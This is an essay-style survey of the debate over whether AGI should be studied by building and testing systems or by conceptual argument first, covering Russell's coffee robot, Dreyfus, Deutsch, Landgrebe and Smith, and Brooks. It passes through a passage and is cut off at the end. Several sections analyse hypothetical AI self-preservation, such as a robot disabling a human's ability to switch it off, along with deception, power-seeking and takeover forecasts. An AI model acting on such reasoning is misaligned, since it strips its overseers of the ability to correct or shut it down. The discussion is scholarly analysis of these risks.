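# Engineering-first and philosophy-first approaches to artificial general intelligence

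## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. Researchers have long argued about how to study such a machine before anyone has one. Some take an engineering-first view and hold that claims about AGI should come mainly from building and testing systems. Others take a philosophy-first view and hold that some questions about AGI need a conceptual or mathematical answer before testing existing systems, or without testing them at all.

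An exchange on Facebook in October 2019 illustrates the disagreement between the two views. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an opinion piece in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The Next Web (2019) covered the argument, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

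Russell placed the robot in a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A human in the model may switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches the human off first. Let the coffee be worth 1, let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers, and let c be the reward the robot loses by pressing the button. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 − c if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is larger than c. In Russell's version c is zero, so any p above zero is enough. This holds even though nobody has programmed in fear, hatred or a survival instinct. The result is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals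 have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

Zador replied that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the terms above, Zador thought c would be large. LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. LeCun also objected to the discussion itself, saying that "until we have a hint of a beginning of a design", the participants were arguing about the sex of angels. Russell argued that if systems optimize a fixed objective, and future systems do so more successfully, we can see the problem today without knowing how those systems will work.

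Russell reasoned from the machine's goal, while LeCun asked to see an actual machine. LeCun has kept to that position, telling TIME that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as requiring a "semi credible design". Russell's result is correct for the MDP he defined, and nothing in the replies shows otherwise. But the calculation cannot settle whether any machine people build will resemble that MDP.

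### Building AGI and judging its safety

The reviewer who wrote *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later warned that the thread may disorient a newcomer, partly because the participants kept moving between two questions, how to build AGI and how to tell whether it will be safe. LeCun was discussing how to build it when he remarked that in 2019 nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that invents new strategies in the real world. Russell's coffee robot example concerns safety, but he also drew a conclusion from it about building, that researchers should stop making machines that optimize a fixed, known objective.

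A person may answer the two questions differently. Someone can expect AGI to come from large training runs, without a theory of intelligence, and still doubt that tests on today's systems will show whether it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come close to this combination. They describe current AIs as products of training that nobody crafted by hand, but they judge superhuman AI before it exists. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will lose control of it by default.

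Researchers' choice of method is also separate from how worried they are about AI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the study of deep learning as largely an experimental science, in which the big training runs are themselves experiments and sometimes surprise the people running them. Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory of how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and expects none soon without help from more powerful AI. Pachocki therefore puts great weight on experiments to check alignment methods, which aim to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is an engineering-first answer to both questions, but Pachocki also calls for extreme caution and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

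### Steinhardt's "Engineering" and "Philosophy"

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave the best-known definitions of the two approaches to safety. He was writing about risks from future machine-learning systems, so his definitions have little to do with how to build AGI.

As Steinhardt defines it, the Engineering approach starts from experience with existing or past systems. Its followers look for problems that are already serious, or small ones they have reason to expect will grow. Working from the bottom up keeps them in touch with the best current systems, but it also limits what they imagine to those systems.

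The Philosophy approach starts with the limiting case of very advanced systems. People who follow it consider scenarios that no current system could produce, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. They are willing to reason with abstractions before they know many details and take only broad inspiration from current systems.

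The two approaches overlap more than their reputations suggest. Steinhardt's first example of this is misaligned objectives, where a system pursues something other than what people wanted. Both camps think this is an important problem that will probably get worse, but for different reasons. Engineers can point to Facebook's recommender system, while the philosophical camp relies on conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The philosophical camp is also more confident that the problem is large, and thinks it could threaten humanity's existence.

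The second example is robustness, which both camps care about and which means whether a system still works in conditions unlike its training. An engineer may think of a self-driving car that meets a situation missing from its data. People in the philosophical camp tend to see that as a temporary fault that more data will fix. They worry about cases where humans could not supply the data even in principle. A developer can collect more footage of snowy roads, but it is much less clear what correct examples to collect for a task whose answers no human can judge.

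The same difference affects which tasks researchers choose to study. Engineers favour tasks that current systems do badly, giving more weight to those that are important and representative. Philosophers choose tasks for an abstract property that seems likely to matter later, such as deception that a model learns by imitation. Steinhardt thought the distinction also applied outside safety. In law, an engineer might ask how to regulate self-driving cars, while a philosopher might ask whether AI in the courts could undermine liberal democracy.

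In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers tended to find the philosophical work confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers thought most engineering work was at best irrelevant to long-term safety. Steinhardt came from the engineering side and ended up between the two, believing that no single approach is good enough. He thinks machine-learning researchers underrate thought experiments and the philosophical camp underrates data, which is useful partly because we can learn a good deal about later systems from experiments on current ones.

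### How developers make current models

Both camps now argue about the same kind of machine, and some of the dispute comes from the unusual way developers make it. Leading AI systems use deep learning. Developers set up a layered network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, in which each connection has a strength, or weight. They give the network examples rather than writing instructions for the task. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and it repeats this an enormous number of times.

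The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as a stage in which developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task.

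Post-training then adapts the base model. Developers may train it further on selected material, such as a large set of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a procedure scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes the scores reflect which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether the answer is right. Training models to write out intermediate steps before they answer has greatly improved results in those fields. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so the industry's daily practice is already engineering-first.

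Russell's robot and a trained model relate to reward differently. An optimal agent in an MDP chooses the best action for its reward by definition. A trained model does whatever its weights lead it to do, and the reward shaped those weights earlier. LeCun made a similar point in 2019: people trained the systems of the day in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to it. He concluded that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That conclusion is now dated, because developers connect models to memory, web browsers and other tools, and the resulting agents plan and act towards goals that users state in ordinary language, with limited human oversight. It is still an open question whether such an agent reasons about its goal in the way the MDP assumes.

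Many researchers say that developers grow language models rather than design them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasted these models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it, but when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei compared developing a model to raising a plant, because developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the detailed structure then emerges by itself. Researchers can recover some of that structure afterwards. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million internal features, which are roughly concepts, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

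The sides hardly differ on this description. Pachocki also calls AI "grown more than designed", and Yudkowsky and Soares use the heading "Grown, Not Crafted" in the online *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree about what to conclude from it. Amodei noted that ignorance of the inner workings weakens both kinds of argument. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or to seek power, and for the same reason nobody can easily produce definitive evidence that it has. This leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and Amodei could sympathize with both reactions.

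### Two meanings of "black box"

People on all sides of this debate use the phrase "black box", but in two senses that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they mean a trained system whose internal workings people cannot yet read, which is better called an opaque model. At other times they mean a black-box argument, which is based on an AGI's goals and abilities and concludes what it would do without specifying its internal workings. Russell's argument is of this second kind, as he indicated when he claimed that we need not know how a future system achieves its objectives.

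Grace, Young and Hart (2024) call opaque models "black boxes" in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*. They argue that people have mostly developed technology by understanding the relevant mechanisms, but that AI developers repeatedly modify a random system until it behaves as they want, and so do not understand the mechanisms it ends up using. In their view, systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences, which could be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. They list two objections. The first is that drug developers also seem to work by trial and error with little understanding of mechanism, so the situation may not be so rare. The second is that the argument does not estimate the size of the risk, which could be unusually high for a technology and still negligible for humanity as a whole.

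This argument is about opacity and would lose its force if researchers learned to read the models. Russell's argument would keep its force, because the coffee robot presses the button even though every part of its world is open to inspection. Better tools for reading models could still help researchers decide whether Russell's premises hold for a given system, for instance by showing whether it represents a goal at all. The opposite confusion is also possible, because a researcher can study an opaque model entirely by experiment, without making any black-box arguments.

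### Thought experiments and falsifiable claims

The coffee robot is also a thought experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), the usual procedure is to imagine a situation, let it run or do something to it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge stopped it, and that thing is itself in space. He concluded that space is infinite. This attractive reasoning fails because a space can be finite and have no edge. A circle is a one-dimensional example.

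Other thought experiments have worked very well. Simon Stevin, who died in 1620, asked whether a chain draped over two frictionless slopes would slide. If its ends were joined by extra links hanging underneath, any sliding would go on for ever. Perpetual motion is impossible, so the chain must already have been in balance. The physicist Ernst Mach believed such thought experiments succeed because they draw on instinctive knowledge from past experience. If he was right, thought experiments about AGI have weaker support than Stevin's, because nobody has experience of AGI. The coffee robot example partly avoids this problem because a calculation supports it, but the calculation covers only the toy world.

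People can also answer a thought experiment by changing it, as Zador did when he added protector robots to Russell's story. But two such stories can seem equally plausible, and then people need another way to decide between them.

Engineering-first researchers want claims about AGI to be testable, so they ask for falsifiable ones. The philosopher Karl Popper introduced this standard in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, one white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black. But a claim can be logically falsifiable even when nobody can make the observation that would contradict it, and claims about AGI often have this problem.

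Anyone with access to a particular model can test the prediction that, given a task and access to its own off switch, it will disable the switch in at least one run out of a hundred. Russell's result about the MDP is mathematical, so one checks it by checking the proof, and no observation is needed. The forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares is harder to test. A superhuman AI that was built without unusual precautions and stayed under control would be evidence against it. But nobody can make that observation without building the machine, and if the forecast is right, the people running the test will lose control of it. In the meantime, researchers can use the same reasoning to derive narrower predictions about existing models, test those, and argue about how much a result from a weaker system should count.

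## The case for understanding intelligence before building it

Some critics of engineering-first research argue that people cannot engineer what they do not understand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the physicist David Deutsch and, writing together, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have made versions of this argument. Dreyfus thought digital computers were the wrong kind of machine for most intelligent work. Deutsch is sure that a computer could be an AGI but believes someone must first explain creativity. Landgrebe and Smith believe nobody will ever have the understanding that AGI would require. All four focus much more on whether and how AGI can be built than on whether it would be safe.

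### Dreyfus's attack on early AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, later asked Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Simon ran there with Allen Newell (Brey 2001), and Dreyfus wrote a famously rude report.

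Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI forecasts with the results and found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation. Researchers succeeded early on easy tasks, made large claims and then stalled. Dreyfus also found that historians credit Pappus, around AD 300, with a proof about isosceles triangles that a geometry program had produced. One reviewer had praised the program, saying that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed the proof.

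Dreyfus criticised what he called the associationist assumption, that all human thinking consists of simple, definite steps like those of a digital computer. If that is true, programmers only have to find the steps, and any failure only delays success. Dreyfus argued that the field's own evidence counted against the assumption. Newell and Simon had asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared their words with the steps of a program called the General Problem Solver. The two matched with five exceptions, including one in which the person went back and corrected an earlier move and the program did nothing equivalent. Newell and Simon still concluded that a finite set of definite laws could explain such behaviour. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

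Dreyfus took another example from chess. A player in one of these studies first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that players have a background awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness, and that it draws their attention to promising areas. He also thought people can tell what is essential to a problem from what isn't, and can leave an ambiguity unresolved until they need to resolve it. He believed digital computers could do none of these things.

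His argument for a permanent limit assumes that a digital computer can only process explicit, unambiguous pieces of information, and that nobody can list in advance everything that may matter in ordinary life. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at each horse's age, jockey and past form, but sometimes the deciding fact is that a horse is allergic to goldenrod. A machine can't check every possibly relevant fact, because it would never finish, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that matters. A programmer could add a rule for picking out the relevant facts, but that rule would need another rule to guide it, and so on without end.

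Dreyfus accepted the objection that a computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain is a physical object. But nobody knew the equations that describe the brain, and he thought solving them would take far too long even for the simplest reaction.

From this he predicted that computers would do well at rote tasks and simple formal ones such as noughts and crosses. He expected only slight progress in complex formal areas, such as chess and proving theorems in undecidable branches of mathematics, where no single procedure can settle every statement. He thought computers could not manage everyday activities such as using natural language at all. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that real progress would need non-digital machines.

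### Papert's reply and the chess match

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, thought Dreyfus's report was incompetent. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. Papert found the claim about limits in principle either too vague to assess or equally true of people, since human bettors also overlook details such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod. He objected to the claim of stagnation because Dreyfus had relied mostly on early papers reprinted in anthologies.

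Papert's most serious complaint was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as evidence that no algorithm could succeed. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had classed draughts as programmable and chess as not. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a draughts position, and 30 in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead then means examining about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess. The second number is roughly 6,000 times the first, but Papert saw no reason to call this a difference in kind. He asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

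Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. While a follow-up paper was in press, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence as the only comment, and Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

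The protest is fair to that one sentence. But Papert used the match to ask a harder question, which was whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If it did, then the reasoning that had placed chess beyond the boundary was unreliable, and nobody should trust it about translation or vision either. If it did not, because it had not beaten the world champion, then the boundary lay beyond what most people can do, and it was misleading to call it near. Dreyfus needed a way to locate the boundary that did not depend on how well the latest programs performed, and his 1965 report does not have one.

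### The Dartmouth proposal and a study of famous predictions

Dreyfus looks better when compared with the people he criticized. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made that comparison in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a study of how far to trust predictions about AI. They counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sorted predictions by type, such as a date or a plan, and by method, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or an expert's judgement. They then looked for hidden assumptions and asked whether each prediction had been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

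There are grounds to distrust expert forecasts of AGI. Earlier research found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI get almost no such feedback. One study examined 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', so experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. More than a third of all the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions.

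One of the five cases they examined closely was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people study the subject for two months. They based the project on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected to make significant progress on at least one of these problems that summer.

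Armstrong and colleagues judged this forecast wildly inaccurate, but thought it would have seemed the most reliable one available. The organizers knew more about computing than almost anyone, had broken the problem into parts, and had a record of turning hard problems into simple models that worked. In 1955 nobody had strong reasons to think that understanding English would be harder for a computer than the difficult mathematics it could already do. The study's main criticism was that the organizers could formalize only a little of their informal understanding of certain concepts, but assumed they could formalize the rest.

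Armstrong and colleagues classed Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no special knowledge of computers, but found his predictions remarkably prescient. He foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he was often right for the right reasons. For example, he predicted how much trouble ambiguity would cause. He went wrong by pushing his claims to extremes. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and produce understandable translations of most passages. Armstrong and colleagues were struck that Dreyfus proved more reliable than the Dartmouth group, which by every reasonable measure should have been more reliable than him. They advised less confidence in general, and warned that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong.

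The comparison is a weak basis for preferring philosophers to engineers. The study selected famous predictions, and Dreyfus is famous partly because he seemed right for a while, whereas most outsiders who were wrong in 1965 have been forgotten. The study's verdict on Dartmouth is also out of date. In 2014 nobody had completed the listed tasks, according to the study, but machines now use language fluently and solve problems that defeated people for decades. The organizers badly underestimated the time and effort needed, but they were much less wrong about what computers could eventually do.

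The Dartmouth group and Dreyfus also shared the assumption that somebody would have to describe intelligence precisely before a computer could be intelligent. The Dartmouth group thought people could write that description and so expected to build intelligent machines, while Dreyfus thought they could not and expected digital computers to fail.

### Deutsch's theory of creativity

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, rejects Dreyfus's doubts about digital machines. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argued that AGI must be possible because of computational universality, a deep property of the laws of physics. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that the brain is a physical system whose thinking is a computation. He said "I am a computer program" in a conversation with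 the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. But in the 2012 essay he also judged that attempts to build AGI had made no progress at all in six decades.

Deutsch takes his explanation for this from Karl Popper, whose standard of falsifiability many engineers admire. In Popper's account, people guess at explanations, criticize the guesses and keep those that survive, rather than extracting theories from observations. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations in this way. He argues that Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, cannot be the whole of thinking, because it can only choose among hypotheses or fine-tune them, and something else has to invent them.

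Deutsch has a similar objection to induction, the idea that we derive theories by assuming the future will resemble the past. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and no exceptions, yet he was not surprised when it began with 20. He understood how people number years, so he did not need to have seen an example of the change.

Readers of the forum LessWrong disputed this argument in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One said that a system which had seen only those calendars would expect 19 again, as would a person who knew nothing else, but that a system which had also learned how counting works could predict 2000. The same reader cited Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones that fit the data. No computer can run the full version, but it shows that learning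 from experience need not mean repeating the last observation. Another reader, more sympathetic to Deutsch, replied that every statistical method rests on assumptions and fails when the process behind the data changes, however much data it has.

Deutsch also objects to building AGI by training because he thinks an AGI would create its own objectives and revise them as it went along. Programmers improved chess engines by narrowing their search to lines of play likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play or invent a better game. Deutsch infers that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion of success, so developers cannot produce an AGI by defining an objective and training a program to meet it.

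Deutsch doubts behavioural tests for the same reason. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Developers might let a program practise against human judges until it fooled them. Deutsch objects that a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer is not necessarily closer to being a person. He is also unimpressed by competent behaviour in new situations. In the interview *David Deutsch*, he told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest is running a very sophisticated program that evolution gave it, and is not being creative.

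Deutsch's best-known example is a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. Programmers could not test for this by checking the program's output against a list of acceptable explanations, because they would already have thought of every explanation on the list. Deutsch concludes that they need to know what kind of algorithm creates explanations before they can write the program. That is a question about the nature of knowledge, so he expects the breakthrough to come from philosophy.

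Evolution poses a difficulty for Deutsch's argument, as his own essays show. It produced human thinking without a theory of creativity, and Deutsch calls this the only known case of thought beginning. When he asks whether people could repeat it with simulated creatures, his main objection is that the experiment would cause vast suffering. That is a good reason not to try, but if thought arose once without a philosophical theory, such a theory cannot be strictly necessary. The practical question is whether training resembles evolution closely enough to produce thought again.

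### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith go further than either Dreyfus or Deutsch. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published in October, restate the argument of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul. Their argument has roughly these premises:

- Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
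- Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
- Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
- Reproducing the behaviour of such a system requires the whole system to function, so partial models are not enough.

They base the premise about mathematics on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average of one case over a long time matches the average over many cases at one moment. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins and loses equally often multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If each gambler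 starts with $1, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about $131, because a few have become very rich, while the typical gambler has about half a cent.

A trained machine learning model performs well on new data if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps producing situations from outside any earlier distribution, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later. The gamble does not show this, because its odds are the same in every round, and a program that watched enough rounds could learn them and calculate both averages correctly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends on their general claim that such systems lack the stable patterns a model would need.

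Supporters of AGI often reply by citing a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that this proves a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. They add that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas the world keeps changing.

They respond similarly to the argument from universality, which Deutsch relies on. Even if a computer could simulate any physical system, simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state for its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Nobody has these or could measure them. Dreyfus made almost the same point in 1965. This argument is a good reply to anyone who plans to build AGI by simulating a brain particle by particle, but developers of current models are not trying to do that.

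Landgrebe and Smith also discount the high scores that models get on benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Models could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Memorized answers raise a score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. Landgrebe and Smith write that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible. But they predict that machines will fail tests on truly new material, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data.

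### The proofs of November 2026

Developers trained larger networks on more data without waiting for any of these theories. By May 2024, according to *Alchemy and AI* (Wollowski, 2024), neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had reported stagnation. The exception was problem solving, and mathematics was the obvious place to examine it.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To get the permanent, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries and adds up the products. The determinant is the same sum with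 minus signs on half the products, and those signs allow shortcuts that make it quick to compute even for large tables. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the table. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field "for now" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

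A day later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. The proof shows that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Aaronson reported that the VP ≠ VNP proofs have been formalized in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, and Maier reported the same for the new exponent.

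These results refute what Dreyfus said about proving theorems. Ordinary digital computers found the proofs, and the theorems are surely the kind of important new ones that Simon expected by 1967. Computers can settle particular mathematical statements even though no procedure can settle all of them, which is close to what Papert had argued. Chess programs had already refuted part of Dreyfus's prediction about complex formal problems, and language models had refuted his claim that natural language was out of reach.

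Dreyfus's account of human thinking has held up much better. Nobody has shown that a chess master unconsciously runs through a list of rules, and the systems that succeeded do not use rules that programmers wrote down. Dreyfus had quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and a neural network fits that description fairly well. In a later lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) criticised programs that manipulate explicit symbols, and he was largely right about them. But in 1965 he had said that digital computers themselves were the obstacle. He did not foresee that a digital computer could run a network whose behaviour nobody had specified step by step.

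The proofs also count against part of Deutsch's argument. In his dark matter example, programmers cannot state what a successful answer looks like unless they already have the answer. In mathematics, developers can define success precisely without knowing how to achieve it, because Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before. Nobody could have built the exponent 9/4 into the system either, since most experts who had a guess guessed 2. A program can therefore produce important new knowledge before philosophers have a theory of creativity.

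The 2014 study cited Deutsch when it distinguished goals that need only hard work and resources from goals that need new insight, which is much harder to predict. Its example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. At least in mathematics, the hard work of training larger models seems to have produced the insight.

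Physics has no equivalent of Lean for explanations. Deutsch could say that a checked proof shows that a statement is true without explaining much, and that people posed both problems decades ago. The test he has accepted covers both explanation and the choice of problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed it to him in a conversation on 24 September 2025, which SlashGear covered in *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. A future model would pass if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could explain how it did so and why it picked that problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He regards human thinking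 as mainly a matter of choosing motivations, and the November proofs provide no evidence about that.

The test is hard to apply because a language model can easily write a plausible story about why it chose a problem, and that story may be false. Researchers would need records of what the system did, or a way to read its internal workings, and they would have to agree on what counts as choosing. Deutsch's claim that training can never produce such a choice has not been refuted, but mainly because nobody has said exactly what observation would refute it.

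Landgrebe and Smith published their prediction about unfamiliar material about six weeks before the proofs appeared. No training set contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because none existed, so the prediction was wrong for mathematics. Leaked benchmark answers, which they also complain about, cannot explain the result either. The systems may well have recombined techniques from published papers, as Landgrebe and Smith might reply, but human mathematicians work in much the same way. If recombination is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, then failing to go beyond it is not much of a limitation.

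Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility thesis is harder to refute. They never denied that computers can handle systems with fixed rules, and mathematics is such a system. Producing a proof does not show that a machine could run a company for ten years while its customers, competitors and laws all changed. But their argument has a gap, because the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. People have no guarantee of coping with new situations either, and they manage well enough without a complete mathematical model of the world. Whether AGI is possible therefore depends largely on what it has to do. Partial models may always fall short of reproducing everything a human organism does, as Landgrebe and Smith maintain, but they might be good enough to do most of the intellectual work that people do, which can be tested only by building them.

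## The case for building first and forming theories from experiment

Engineering-first researchers also have an argument for building first that does not depend on whether AGI is possible. They think people reason badly about intelligence until they can correct their ideas by testing them on a working machine, so a useful theory of AGI has to come from experiments with early systems.

### Brooks's robots

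In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) used this argument to criticize his own field. Most AI researchers then divided intelligence into parts such as vision, planning and language, and each group worked on one part. Brooks thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to know what the parts were or what information should pass between them. Someone who writes only a planning program has to assume that another group's vision program will supply the descriptions it needs, and the work never tests that assumption.

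One of Brooks's examples was a puzzle about reaching bananas that hang too high. The programmer tells the program that there is a chair and that a person can stand on a chair, and the program works out how to reach the bananas. But the programmer has already done the hard part, picking out the few facts that matter from everything in the room. Dreyfus had raised much the same difficulty in 1965 and concluded that digital computers would fail, while Brooks concluded that researchers should build whole machines and try them in the real world.

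Brooks's team built mobile robots in layers. The lowest layer only stopped the robot from bumping into things. Once that worked, the team added a layer that made the robot wander, and then one that sent it to explore distant places. Each layer linked sensors to movement directly and ran in parallel with the others, and no central program kept a model of the world. The team had a complete robot to test at every stage, so they soon discovered wrong assumptions, for example when the robot hit a wall. Brooks reported that the robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

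Brooks also wanted AI research to follow the course of evolution, as Anna Jordanous (2020) explains in a reflection on the paper. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than to get from those animals to language and reasoning. Brooks therefore expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple once perception and movement worked.

AI did not develop in that order, since language models learned to write fluently and prove theorems without ever moving through a room. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni answered Brooks that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. He suggested operating systems and databases instead, where experiments cost less and need less expertise. Today's agents, which work through browsers and other software, are close to what he had in mind. Brooks's objection to internal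 representations has also weakened, since Anthropic's researchers found millions of features resembling concepts inside a single model. But nobody wrote those features by hand, and developers now test complete systems at every stage, as Brooks advised.

### Goertzel's reply to the Singularity Institute

By 2010 builders also had to answer the charge that their work was dangerous. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and commenters on his blog were telling him that if it succeeded it would kill everyone. Many of them had got the idea from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research there. He replied to the charge in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

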